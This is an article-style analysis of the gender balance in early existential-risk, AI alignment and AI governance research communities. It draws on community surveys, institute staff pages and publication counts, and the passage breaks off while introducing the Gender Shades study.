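# Gender imbalance in early AI governance and existential-risk research communities

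## The communities in question and how their gender balance is counted

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People have worried about such risks at least since the first nuclear weapons, but the academic field that studies them as one subject, existential risk studies, is young. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), which traced the field through a bibliographic database, reports that as late as 2010 only about ten documents a year mentioned it or the related term "global catastrophic risk". By 2023 the figure was more than 150. Many of the field's early scholars were especially interested in artificial intelligence, and two specialisms developed around that interest. Alignment research is the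 technical work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. AI governance research studies the policies, institutions and norms that steer how people build and use advanced AI.

A small number of people founded these fields, and most were men. In the neighbouring field of AI ethics and fairness, many of the best-known figures were women. People dispute how big the difference was, what caused it and whether it changed what researchers studied.

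"Early" here means roughly 2000 to 2022, from the founding of the oldest institute in the group to the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, after which extinction risk from AI became a subject of general public debate. For most of this period a few small organisations dominated the field, so one or two appointments could visibly change its makeup.

### The institutes

The oldest of these groups is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that. It took its present name in 2013. It was still small in 2016,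 when it spent about $2 million a year and its director told the grantmaker Open Philanthropy that $3–4 million would pay for nine core researchers and some support.

Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, giving the field an academic base, and recruited from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, recalls in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that it had three salaried researchers besides the director in its first years and around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. AI was one of several interests until about 2011, when it became a main one. The philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring in 2020, and FHI closed in April 2024.

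Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) began with a conversation between Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn in a Copenhagen taxi (CSER, 2021). They brought in Martin Rees, who had already written a book on the subject, and the three announced the centre in November 2012. It then had no premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, a 2013 post.

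Tallinn also helped found the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark, according to the EA Forum. FLI's *Our history* page dates its launch at MIT to May 2014. Volunteers coordinated by Krakovna ran the institute at first, and it now has more than 20 full-time staff, according to its *About us* page. In its early years, FLI mattered mostly as a convener and funder. FHI researchers received $1.8 million from its first round of grants in 2015.

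AI governance became a separate specialism later still. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) grew out of a 2016 Yale research group and a 2017 Oxford programme. According to GovAI, Allan Dafoe, who worked on the international politics of AI, founded the centre inside FHI in 2018, and it became an independent non-profit in 2021. It had five full-time researchers according to its 2018 annual report, in which Dafoe described the whole field as "in its infancy". Later annual reports show that the core team had grown to seven in 2019 and nine in 2020, when the centre also had 21 affiliates and collaborators.

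### The movements around them and the field beside them

Two much larger communities surrounded these institutes. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and it supplied much of the money and staff for existential-risk work. The rationalist community consists of the readers and writers around the website LessWrong. According to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, the site launched in February 2009 as an offshoot of a group blog that had started in 2006 with FHI's support and to which both Bostrom and Yudkowsky contributed. Each community has thousands of members, many of whom have never worked on AI. EA members also work on global poverty and animal welfare, for instance. A survey of effective altruists therefore covers a much broader group than AI governance researchers, although people often cite it as if it were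 a survey of those researchers.

Even so, these communities overlap. In 2016, Open Philanthropy considered MIRI part of the EA community and outside mainstream academia. By July 2022 it had given over $14.7 million to MIRI and nearly $3 million to GovAI, according to the EA Forum's entries *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* and *Centre for the Governance of AI*. It also gave FHI £13.3 million in a single grant in 2018. People also moved between the organizations. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was an administrator at FHI before becoming CSER's founding executive director, and he now sits on GovAI's board. Daniel Dewey worked on AI safety at FHI and later, at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

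The staff lists and community surveys are not independent samples, because the same person may appear in several of them. Five overlapping lists that all lean male are therefore weaker evidence of a general pattern than five lists with no overlap would be.

The AI ethics and fairness field studies harms that AI already does, such as bias, surveillance and exploitation, and who is responsible for them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, and trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. They identified 6,442 papers on either subject in the proceedings of twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and sorted the authors by the keywords in their papers. They found that 7,264 authors used only ethics vocabulary, 9,634 used only safety vocabulary, and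 3,792 used both. "Safety" in this count includes technical work on making models robust, so probably only a small part of those 9,634 people had any connection with the institutes above.

Roytburg and Miller also found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The separation is real but less complete than this figure suggests, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used vocabulary from both lists. The institutes also had contact with ethics researchers. In 2020 GovAI co-organised a workshop on the broader impacts of AI research whose speakers included Timnit Gebru and Deborah Raji, two of the most prominent people in AI ethics.

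### Three accounts of the imbalance

Critics argue that because the people asking what could go wrong with AI were mostly men, the field neglected harms that fall mainly on other people. A common reply is that the field was mostly male because it recruited from a few subjects, such as computer science and philosophy, that were mostly male themselves. A rival explanation is that the communities' own culture put women off and that they recruited through networks that did not reach women.

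These accounts can all be true at once, and the critics' charge is more about the effects of the imbalance than its causes. A field could be mostly male because philosophy is mostly male, and still overlook things as a result. Jehn and colleagues mention both the feeder disciplines and barriers such as biased professional networks as likely causes, but do not try to measure how much each contributed. Evidence could still help distinguish the accounts. If the field only mirrored its feeder disciplines, its share of women should be close to theirs. If culture and recruitment caused the imbalance, the share should be lower than that, or women should leave faster than men. If the imbalance led to neglect, men and women with the same training should differ in the risks they take seriously or the topics they choose. All these comparisons depend on counts of women, which are less reliable than they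 look.

### Ratios, shares and ways of counting

Some writers give the balance as a ratio of men to women and others as a percentage. The simplest way to compare these figures is to convert them to the share of women, meaning women as a percentage of everyone counted. With *r* men for every woman, the share is 1/(1 + *r*). Nine men to one woman is 10% women, 4 to 1 is 20% (often mistaken for 25%), and 2 to 1 is 33%. The formula assumes that everyone is either a man or a woman. In a group of 70 men, 25 women and 5 non-binary people, the share of women is 25% but the formula gives 26%, a difference small enough to ignore for most purposes here.

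The EA and rationalist communities have no membership roll to sample at random, so organisers run opt-in surveys by posting a link that anyone can choose to answer. Their great advantage is that respondents state their own gender, but nobody knows how those who answer differ from those who don't. In a hypothetical community of 1,000 people, 250 of them women, a survey would show 33% women if 30% of the women and 20% of the men responded, and 18% if those rates were swapped. The true figure is 25% in both cases, and a bigger sample with the same response rates would be just as wrong. Analysts can reweight the answers to match a community's real make-up only if they know it, and that make-up is what they are trying to find out. Surveys are more reliable for tracking change over time, as long as the same sorts of people keep answering.

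Counting the people on an institute's staff page avoids non-response, and web archives make it possible to go back years. The difficulty is deciding who is a researcher. In 2026 GovAI's *Team* page has about 60 staff, plus 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows. Around two dozen of the staff are research fellows, visiting fellows or research scholars. The rest include research managers, an editor, a policy adviser and many people in hiring and operations. Judging by first names, women make up about half of the whole staff but only about a third of the fellows and scholars, so the same page can support a high or a low figure without either being false.

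The early institutes were also so small that chance alone could produce striking figures. The FHI timeline lists four researchers joining in 2006: Rebecca Roache, Anders Sandberg, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Nicholas Shackel. Half of them were women, in a field with a reputation for being overwhelmingly male. Hillerbrand left in October 2008, and without her the share among those hires falls to 33%. Conversely, an institute that picked five researchers at random from a pool with 25% women would have no women about 24% of the time (0.75⁵). A single staff page from a small institute is therefore very weak evidence of hiring bias in either direction. Pooling several institutes or years helps, but less so when the same people appear in more than one.

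Publications can have thousands of authors in total, so researchers usually use software to infer gender from first names. Jehn and colleagues used a tool called gender-guesser. They acknowledge that it can get individuals wrong and has no category for people outside the male–female binary, but they don't consider the individual errors a problem because they report only totals.

When software guesses gender from names, its mistakes cancel out in the total only if it misclassifies as many women as men. In a field with more men than women, equal error rates don't produce equal numbers of mistakes. Suppose that 25% of authors are women and the tool misreads 5% of each group. In every 100 authors, it counts about 1 woman as a man and almost 4 men as women, and so reports 27.5% women. The software also can't classify some names. Many Chinese names lose their clues to gender in the Latin alphabet,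 some journals print only initials, and both men and women are called Alex or Charlie. If the analyst drops such authors, the result describes only those with clearly gendered names, who are disproportionately European and American. Looking up each author's photograph and pronouns gives better results, but few people will do that for more than a few hundred names.

A publication count also covers a different population from a staff page. Jehn and colleagues began with all 3,437 documents in the database that mention existential or global catastrophic risk, and kept 1,105 after screening. Some of the remaining authors are epidemiologists or climate scientists who used the phrase in a paper on something else and may never have met anyone from FHI or MIRI. If those fields have more women, the published literature will look more balanced than the institutes that founded the subject.

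## What community surveys show

The longest series of gender figures comes from effective altruism, whose members have stated their gender in eight surveys since 2014. The research organisation Rethink Priorities now runs these surveys.

| Survey | People who stated their gender | Men | Women | 95% interval for women | Other answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 863 | 75.9% | 22.5% | 19.7–25.4% | 1.6% |
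| 2015 | 1,911 | 73.8% | 24.2% | 22.2–26.2% | 2.0% |
| 2017 | 1,160 | 71.8% | 26.1% | 23.5–28.8% | 2.1% |
| 2018 | 2,651 | 67.9% | 29.8% | 28.0–31.6% | 2.4% |
| 2019 | 2,111 | 70.2% | 27.5% | 25.5–29.5% | 2.3% |
| 2020 | 1,621 | 70.5% | 26.5% | 24.2–28.8% | 3.0% |
| 2022 | 3,245 | 66.2% | 29.3% | 27.6–31.0% | 4.5% |
| 2024 | 1,916 | 68.8% | 26.3% | 24.2–28.4% | 4.9% |

The intervals allow for chance as if the respondents were a random sample of EA members. They aren't, so the real uncertainty is larger.

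The share of women in EA rose by about seven percentage points between 2014 and 2018. Since then it has moved between 26% and 30% without a clear direction. It was just under four points higher in 2024 than in 2014, though comparing only 2018 with 2024 would suggest that EA was becoming more male.

The latest fall, three points between 2022 and 2024, is a little more than chance would usually produce. Two random samples of these sizes from an unchanged population would differ by that much about one time in fifty. But the number of completed surveys also fell, from 3,567 to 2,078, and the organisers suspect that less engaged members are the most likely to skip the survey. Part of the three-point fall may therefore reflect who answered. The 2017 figure also needs some care, because Willem Sleegers and David Moss, in *EA Survey 2022*, describe that year as a strange outlier whose data look odd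 in several unrelated comparisons.

### More women among recent joiners

Respondents also give the year they first got involved in EA, and those who joined recently include more women than those who joined long ago. Sleegers and Moss found this in the 2022 data and in earlier surveys, and the pattern appeared again in 2024. Despite this pattern, the table does not show EA becoming steadily more balanced after 2018.

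This pattern could have arisen because EA recruited more women over time, or because women left faster than men, leaving a smaller share of women in the older intakes. Sleegers and Moss illustrate the second possibility with a hypothetical example in which 50 men and 50 women join in each of 2018, 2019 and 2020, and every intake then loses ten women and five men a year. In a 2020 survey, women would make up 50% of that year's joiners, 47% of those from 2019 and 43% of those from 2018. EA would appear to be recruiting a larger share of women each year, even though recruitment had not changed.

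The flat overall share of women is some evidence against recruitment as the full explanation. A community of 2,000 people, a quarter of them women, might gain 400 members a year, a third of them women. If nobody left, the share of women would be 26.4% after one year, a change too small for these surveys to detect. After six years it would be 29.5%, which they should detect. The share would rise faster if older members left at the same rate regardless of gender. The actual share was three and a half points lower in 2024 than six years earlier.

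If women left faster than men, that would explain both facts, but Sleegers and Moss compared the same intakes across successive surveys up to 2022 and found no significant difference in dropout. They could easily have missed a small difference, since the share of women in an intake of 300 respondents is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. Changes in who answers the surveys could also have hidden a real improvement. The safest reading is that newcomers to EA have been less male than its veterans, for reasons that can't be determined from the surveys, and that this has not yet changed the gender balance of the movement as a whole.

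### Before joining and after

Some of the imbalance arises before anyone joins. In a discussion of the 2022 EA Survey results, Moss mentioned separate polling in which men outnumbered women by about 3 to 2 among people who had heard of effective altruism (EA). The survey itself had 2.26 men for every woman. If both figures are right, men were about 1.5 times as likely as women to have heard of EA, and men who had heard of it were about 1.5 times as likely as women who had to end up in the survey, so the two steps contribute about equally. This estimate is rough because the polling seems to have covered Americans, while the EA Survey is open to people in any country.

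Men and women in EA also choose different work. In 2024, 20.2% of men and 14% of women named research as their main strategy for having an impact through their careers. Women more often named organisation-building skills (13% against 7.8%), community building (8.5% against 5%) and communication (7.5% against 4.1%). Applying the research percentages to the numbers in the table gives about 266 men and 71 women, so women make up 21% of the would-be researchers, five points below their share of the whole survey. "Research" here covers every subject from malaria to animal welfare, so the 21% is not an estimate for existential risk. But because women in EA choose research less often than men, their share of the whole survey is likely to be higher than their share of any group of EA researchers.

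Women were slightly more likely than men to plan a career in government and policy, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten

The rationalist community is much more male than EA. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, ran the early surveys of LessWrong readers. In 2011, 972 of the 1,090 respondents were men and 92 (8.4%) were women. He called the site "abysmally male-dominated", but the share of women had tripled since a 2009 survey of 166 people, which implies it was near 3% then.

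Turnout then rose to 3,083 in 2016 and fell to 61 in 2020. A new organiser revived the survey in 2022 and published the answers as *2022 Survey Results*. The revived surveys had separate questions about sex and gender, and the two give different shares.

| LessWrong survey | Respondents | Female by sex | Women by gender | Cisgender women | Transgender women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
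| 2011 | 1,090 | not asked separately | 8.4% | not asked separately | not asked separately |
| 2022 | 186 | 11.5% | 13.1% | 9.8% | 3.3% |
| 2023 | 558 | 10.7% | 15.5% | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| 2024 | 279 | 8.4% | 11.7% | 6.6% | 5.1% |

The 2011 row is not quite comparable with the others. That survey's form offered a single list of options with a separate transgender category, which seven people (0.6%) chose, so the 92 women probably include few transgender women. If so, most of the apparent growth in the share of women since 2011 comes from transgender women. The share of cisgender women was between 6.6% and 9.8% in the three recent surveys, about the same as in 2011.

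The differences among the recent surveys don't mean much either. The 2022 figure of 13.1% rests on 24 people, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 9% to 19%. The organiser also doubted that the 186 respondents were typical readers. Eleven ran LessWrong meetups regularly and only 19 attended them regularly, an implausible ratio unless the keenest members were much more willing to respond.

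A far larger survey had a similar result. Alexander now writes Astral Codex Ten, a blog that many rationalists read, and 5,975 people took part in its *ACX Survey Results 2025*. In *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, the LessWrong organiser compared the public data with a survey of the American population and reported that 87.8% of the blog's respondents were male and 12.1% female. The organiser warned that an AI had written much of the analysis code, but counting one column leaves little room for error, and the result fitted the organiser's impression that men make up 80% to 90% of the people at meetups.

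With nearly 6,000 respondents, chance is no longer a serious concern, but self-selection still is. The Astral Codex Ten survey is also not an independent check on LessWrong's, since nearly half of LessWrong's 2022 respondents had also taken the blog's survey that year.

In the 2023 LessWrong survey, 43% of respondents had never posted or commented on the site. Only 16% worked or studied in AI, while 35% had practical computing jobs such as programming. These figures describe the audience from which some early AI risk researchers came, which was drawn heavily from computing.

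### Alignment researchers and trainees

In spring 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also works on alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 EA members who did not do technical alignment work. Cameron Berg (2024) reported in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* that women made up about 10% of the alignment researchers and 33% of the EA members.

AE Studio recruited nearly all respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and promised a $40 donation to charity for each eligible response. To qualify, an alignment researcher needed current grant funding, and an EA member had to spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause. The survey reached staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and FHI, and 18% of the alignment group said they led or helped to lead an organisation. But people who worked on alignment without reading either website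 were unlikely to see the invitation, and if women were more common among them, the true share of women would be higher than 10%.

Women made up 10% of the 125 alignment researchers surveyed and 33% of the rest of EA, a gap much too wide to be an accident of sampling. Ten percent of 125 is only 12 or 13 women, so the true share among alignment researchers could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 16%. Even 16% is far below the 33% in the rest of EA, which has a margin of error of about six points.

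The 33% is also higher than the EA Survey's 26.3% for the same year. AE Studio's EA group excluded technical alignment researchers, which would raise the share of women a little, and admitted only people who were active in a cause. Many of them worked on global health or animal welfare. The two figures measure different parts of the movement, so the gap between them doesn't mean that one is right and the other wrong.

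One reader, who gave up on the questionnaire because it was too long, suspected that it had mostly attracted junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment group had funding and about 75% had done the work for more than a year. If the sample did lean towards newcomers, the imbalance among established researchers may be worse than 9 to 1, because the newest respondents seem to have been the least male. Among people with less than six months' experience, there were about 5 men to every woman (17% women). The ratio rose to about 8 to 1 when the cut-off was raised to a year, and higher cut-offs made no visible difference. But only about 30 people in the sample had a year's experience or less, so the ratio for newcomers depends on three or four women and is at most a hint that the field had begun to change.

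Better evidence about newcomers comes from MATS, a training programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with experienced mentors. Its figures come from its own records, so they don't depend on who chose to answer a survey linked on a forum.

| MATS group | Men per woman | Share of women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mentors, winter 2023–24 | 12 | 8% |
| Scholars, winter 2023–24 | 4 | 20% |
| Applicants, winter 2023–24 | 4.6 | 18% |
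| Applicants, summer 2024 | 2.6 | 28% |

In the winter round, women made up a slightly larger share of the scholars than of the applicants. The difference is too small to show that the selectors favoured women, but it is no evidence that selection reduced their share. Most of the gender imbalance among these scholars already existed among the applicants.

The share of women among MATS applicants rose from 18% in the previous round to 28% in summer 2024, about the same as in EA as a whole. MATS took this as a sign of a large recent change in who was entering the field. It may be right, but two rounds are too few to establish a trend, and a summer programme could attract a different mix of students from a winter one.

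### From the wider movement to senior researchers

In 2023 and 2024, women made up 26% of EA Survey respondents, about 20% of MATS trainees, 10% of the alignment researchers surveyed by AE Studio and 8% of MATS mentors. The difference between 10% and 8% could be due to a single mentor, but the drop from EA as a whole to alignment research is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

These snapshots don't follow individual careers, so they can't show whether women were leaving before they reached senior roles. Time lags alone could explain much of the fall in women's share with seniority. People who mentored in 2024 had mostly entered the field years earlier, when it seems to have attracted fewer women, and a higher share of women among newcomers raises the overall share slowly. If a field of 100 people with 10% women adds 33 newcomers in a year, 20% of them women, the overall share rises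 to only about 12.5%.

Alignment research grew partly out of the rationalist community, as well as out of EA. Women make up 10% of the field, much closer to their 12% share of Astral Codex Ten readers than to their 26% share of EA. That is about what one would expect of a field that recruited among LessWrong readers, although a comparison with EA alone would suggest that alignment research loses women.

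None of these surveys sampled early AI governance researchers. AE Studio and MATS came closest, but both collected their figures after 2022 from people who mostly did technical work. FHI was the only founding institute that AE Studio's alignment respondents named as an employer. Critics who quote 9 to 1 as the ratio for AI governance are using a figure from a different specialty and a later period.

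Governance may well have been less male than alignment. MATS compared the research interests of 719 applicants to its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes. Women's interest most exceeded men's in AI governance, while men's most exceeded women's in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. But AI governance was already an established career by 2024, so these applicants' interests may not reflect those of people in the early field.

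## What staff lists and publication records show

The institutes' staff pages show more directly who worked there. In August 2023 Gideon Futerman, who has criticised the field's lack of diversity, counted the women on four organisations' staff pages and posted the results on the EA Forum. He was commenting on Florian Jehn's 2023 post *The 25 researchers who have published the largest number of academic articles*, which listed one woman.

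| Group, August 2023 | Women | Everyone counted | Share of women | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FHI, research staff | 2 | 12 | 17% | 5–45% |
| CSER, research staff | 5 | 28 | 18% | 8–36% |
| Open Philanthropy, AI and biosecurity | 1 | 11 | 9% | 2–38% |
| Rethink Priorities, AI governance | 3 | 13 | 23% | 8–50% |
| Rethink Priorities, existential security | 1 | 5 | 20% | 4–62% |
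| All five groups | 12 | 69 | 17% | 10–28% |

The counts are Futerman's. The total and the confidence intervals are new calculations. The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better for small groups than the standard formula.

FHI had two women among its 12 researchers when Futerman looked, so 17% has no sampling error as a description of FHI that month. The interval matters when people use the figure as evidence of something more general, such as how FHI hired. Suppose FHI hired by drawing names at random from a pool. If 45% of the pool were women, 12 draws would produce two women or fewer about 4% of the time. If only 5% were women, 12 draws would produce two or more about 12% of the time. These results are uncommon, but not rare enough to rule out either pool.

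FHI's figure is therefore compatible with both the 10% share of women among surveyed alignment researchers and the 26% share in EA as a whole. Even the pooled figure barely excludes 10% and doesn't exclude 26%, though it does rule out anything close to parity.

The FHI page also dates from late in the institute's history, three years into the hiring freeze and after the governance team had left in 2021. Sandberg writes that because of the freeze, FHI lost its lead researchers and especially a "promising and diverse" group of junior ones. If "diverse" includes gender, the share of women was probably higher in 2019 than in 2023.

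### Researchers and administrators at Cambridge

Futerman counted 35 full-time staff at CSER, 12 of them women (34%), and 28 researchers, five of them women (18%). The other seven staff were therefore all women. If gender had nothing to do with who held which job, the chance of that would be about 1 in 8,500, a stronger result than such small numbers usually give.

The contrast depends partly on how Futerman sorted people. Since he counted no men outside the researcher group, he must have classed any male directors or project managers as researchers. A January 2025 copy of CSER's staff page lists people by job title, and a count based on first names gives a similar result. All five administrators appear to be women. The director and the academic project manager were men, and the deputy director was a woman.

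The same page lists former staff, so it can be used to check another of Futerman's figures, that women made up 15 of 44 current and former researchers (34%). Excluding administrators, the 2025 page lists 42 current and former staff, of whom at least 15 were women (36%). This count treats people as men if their first name doesn't show their gender, including two people called Alex and one who uses initials, so the true share could be a little higher. Over CSER's history, about a third of its researchers and managers have been women, roughly twice the share that its 2023 staff page suggests.

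In Futerman's count, women were 10 of the 16 former researchers but only 5 of the 28 current ones. Women may have left CSER faster than men, or CSER may have hired more women in its early years. The page doesn't include the dates needed to tell which. Between August 2023 and January 2025, the number of current researchers and managers fell from 28 to 13. Nearly all of the net loss was men, which doesn't fit a simple pattern of women leaving. The number of women fell from five to four, and their share rose from 18% to 31%.

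### Founders, leaders and earlier staff

Futerman acknowledged that his counts ignored seniority. Twelve people founded MIRI, FHI, CSER, FLI and GovAI, including Jaan Tallinn, who helped found two of them. Three were women: Sabine Atkins at MIRI, and Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark at FLI. GovAI also credits Jade Leung with helping to found and lead the centre, and including her would make four women out of 13 founders. Either way, women were a larger share of the founders than of the researchers Futerman counted, although the most influential founders were men.

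Women made up a smaller share of the people who represented FHI in public. Sandberg names eight staff whom the UK parliament invited to present, and only one, the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson, was a woman.

Sandberg's history also includes captioned group photographs. One from the 2017 launch of the governance programme shows five women among nine people, and another from an AI safety discussion in January 2018 shows one woman among six. Neither ratio is a reliable estimate of gender balance, because the photographs show only who was present and the first group included administrative staff. But the ratios are consistent with governance being the less male of the two specialisms.

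GovAI's annual reports provide slightly firmer evidence. They list nine people who joined as staff or affiliates in 2019, excluding short-term fellows, and three visiting researchers who arrived in 2020. Three of these 12 were women, all of them affiliates or visitors: Ulrike Franke, Carina Prunkl and Joslyn Barnhart.

MIRI's page is harder to interpret. A December 2024 copy of *Our Team* lists five leaders, all men, and six research staff, two of them women (Benya Fallenstein and Katja Grace). Women are therefore 33% of the research staff, which is surprisingly high for an institute so closely tied to the rationalist community. However, MIRI describes the research list as incomplete and puts Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares under leadership, although both are known for their research. Counting them as research staff lowers the share to 25%, and leaving out one of the women as well would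 lower it to 14%.

### Who wrote the early governance papers

The people on a staff page may have done very different amounts of research, so authorship is worth checking too. A fresh count of the main publications listed in GovAI's reports for 2018, 2019 and 2020 covers 24 works. Each work counts once, in the year it first appeared in a report, even if GovAI listed it again later under another title. The count leaves out a separate group of papers in the 2020 report, mostly on war and international relations. It also excludes two large collaborations for which GovAI names only the lead author, Miles Brundage: *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which had 59 contributors. Gender is based on first names, or on public information for the few authors, such as Baobao Zhang, whose first names don't make it clear.

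| First listed in | Works | Author credits | Credits held by women | Share of women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 9 | 18 | 2 | 11% |
| 2019 | 9 | 22 | 6 | 27% |
| 2020 | 6 | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| All three years | 24 | 64 | 15 | 23% |

An author credit here means one person's name on one work. The figure for 2018 is low because eight of that year's nine works had only male authors. The two women, Zhang and Grace, both worked on the ninth, GovAI's survey of when machine learning researchers expected AI to exceed human performance.

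Allan Dafoe, GovAI's director, has a large effect on the total because he appears on 13 of the 24 works. Without him, women would hold 29% of the credits. Counting each person once avoids this problem and gives 10 women among 37 authors (27%). Women were the first or only author of six of the 24 works.

Most of these women worked outside GovAI, though. The reports list only Zhang, Leung and Prunkl as GovAI staff or affiliates, compared with 14 of the men. Women were therefore 3 of 17 authors (18%) within GovAI's own network, almost the same as Futerman's pooled figure. Including the wider group of collaborators raises the share to 27%.

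These figures suggest that women made up between a sixth and a quarter of early AI governance researchers. The 18% figure is based on only three women, too few to establish that governance had a higher share of women than alignment did.

The contrast with writing on existential risk in general may be sharper. GovAI's 2019 report also mentions *Long Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, a paper to which one GovAI researcher contributed. Karin Kuhlemann was the only woman among its 14 authors, who came from across the field. One paper is weak evidence, since authors tend to recruit people they know, but this one's author list includes many of the best-known people in the early field.

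GovAI's share of women may have risen a little since then. Its 2026 team page lists 26 people with research titles, of whom 27% to 35% are women, depending on the sex of two people with unisex first names.

### The published literature

Jehn, whose list of 25 prompted Futerman's count, was first author of a much broader study in 2025. The team inferred gender from authors' first names on 1,105 documents. They sorted the documents into ten clusters by how many references they shared, on the principle that papers citing the same works usually belong to the same research tradition.

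About 75% of the authors were men. The imbalance was greatest in the cluster on global resilience and food security, where roughly 85% were men. That cluster covers how people could feed themselves after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption. The clusters on AI, on risk management and on the field's foundations were also heavily male. Only the pandemic and biotechnology clusters had close to equal numbers of men and women.

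The share of women in the early field was probably lower than the overall 25%. According to Jehn and colleagues, most papers in the pandemic cluster use "existential risk" loosely to mean that pandemics are dangerous, not in Bostrom's sense. Papers in the biotechnology cluster seldom make an explicit connection with existential risk. Removing these two clusters, the most balanced of the ten, would lower the share of women. The pandemic cluster also grew sharply in 2020, whereas the foundations and governance clusters dominated the literature before 2010.

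The search also missed much of the writing on AI. Jehn and colleagues note that researchers often publish technical work on advanced AI on the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum instead of in journals. They cite an earlier study that found only a small fraction of AI alignment research in traditional academic outlets. Women made up far less than 25% of respondents in the surveys of alignment researchers and LessWrong readers, so including the forum work would probably make the literature look more male.

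None of the ten most prolific authors was a woman. Given the field's 25% share of women, ten names drawn at random would include no women about 6% of the time. Many of the ten came from the food-security cluster, where a small group writes most of the papers and 15% of authors are women. At that share, the chance rises to about 20%. The absence of women from the top ten therefore suggests an extra barrier between publishing at all and publishing a lot, but it isn't strong evidence of one.

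Jehn and colleagues conclude from the field's most prominent works that its most influential researchers are Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Milan Ćirković. All three are men, and Bostrom and Ord spent years at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI).

### The list of 25 authors

Jehn's 2023 list used a different source, The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), a CSER website that uses machine learning to find papers that may be relevant. Volunteers then judge the papers. Jehn ranked authors by how many of the accepted papers they had written, and published the top 25. The only woman on the list was Graciela Chichilnisky of Columbia University, in 17th place. Jehn saw this as a problem for the field to fix, and argued that one woman in 25 was very unlikely to happen by chance.

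If women make up a share *p* of all the researchers, the chance that 25 drawn at random include at most one woman is (1 − *p*)²⁵ + 25*p*(1 − *p*)²⁴.

| Share of women in the pool | Chance of one woman or none |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | less than one in a million |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 17% | 6% |
| 10% | 27% |

Jehn was right if the list is compared with a field split equally between men and women, but few people think this field was. The result would still be surprising if women made up 25% of the field, as in the published literature, but only mildly unusual if they made up 17%, as in Futerman's staff count. The list is good evidence that the field was mostly male, which the staff pages already showed, and weaker evidence that women in it were less likely to reach the top.

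A ranking by output is also not a random sample, because it favours people with long careers, who entered academia when fewer women did. Co-authors also rise in the ranking together, because a joint paper adds one to each person's total. Four of the 25 belonged to a single organisation, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which dominates research on food after a catastrophe. If such links made the 25 names only as informative as 15 independent draws from a pool that was 25% women, the chance of finding at most one woman would be 8% instead of 0.7%.

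The list also extends far beyond the founding institutes. Jehn gives a current or former affiliation with FHI or CSER for only five of the 25, and with MIRI, FLI or GovAI for none. The others include the biologist Paul Ehrlich, the climate economist Richard Tol and several specialists in asteroid impacts or the effects of nuclear war. The hiring practices of a few institutes in Oxford, Cambridge and California don't explain the shortage of women in those subjects.

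Commenters on Jehn's post raised other objections. Larks thought the ranking mostly reflected how databases format and tag research. Larks argued that Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had contributed more than many of the men listed, and that her absence was a flaw in the data, not a result of social dynamics. Jehn accepted that the list missed work outside academia but still considered it a good guide to what people in the field regarded as part of it. Daniel_Eth suggested that men might be more likely to churn out mediocre papers but offered no evidence, and Jehn replied that there was none. Linch found Futerman's figures more representative than Jehn's, and estimated that women made up 10–20% of the people whose work Linch would discuss or cite.

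The most concrete complaint concerned Jess Whittlestone, a former senior researcher at CSER who co-wrote one of the early governance papers counted above. TERRA contained only one of her papers, and Jehn agreed that its search terms had probably missed the rest. Such omissions matter in a list this short. If better data had replaced two of the men with women, three of the 25 people listed would have been women. A random draw of 25 people from a pool with 25% women would include three or fewer women about 10% of the time.

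## How the AI ethics and fairness field differs

People often describe AI ethics and fairness as women-led because of its best-known women, who include Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell, Kate Crawford, Meredith Whittaker, Safiya Noble and Deborah Raji. The description fits the field's most visible figures and several of its institutes, but men write roughly two-thirds of its papers.

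### Gender Shades

The field's best-known study grew out of Buolamwini's trouble with face-detection software. In a 2018 New York Times essay, *When the robot doesn't see dark skin*, she recalled that a program she used as a student couldn't detect her face, and that later, at the MIT Media Lab, she wore a white mask so that the software would detect her.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify photographed faces as male or female. The existing test sets were unsuitable because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin, and darker-skinned women made up less than 8% of either. On either set, a program could misclassify a third of those women and lose less than three percentage points of overall accuracy.

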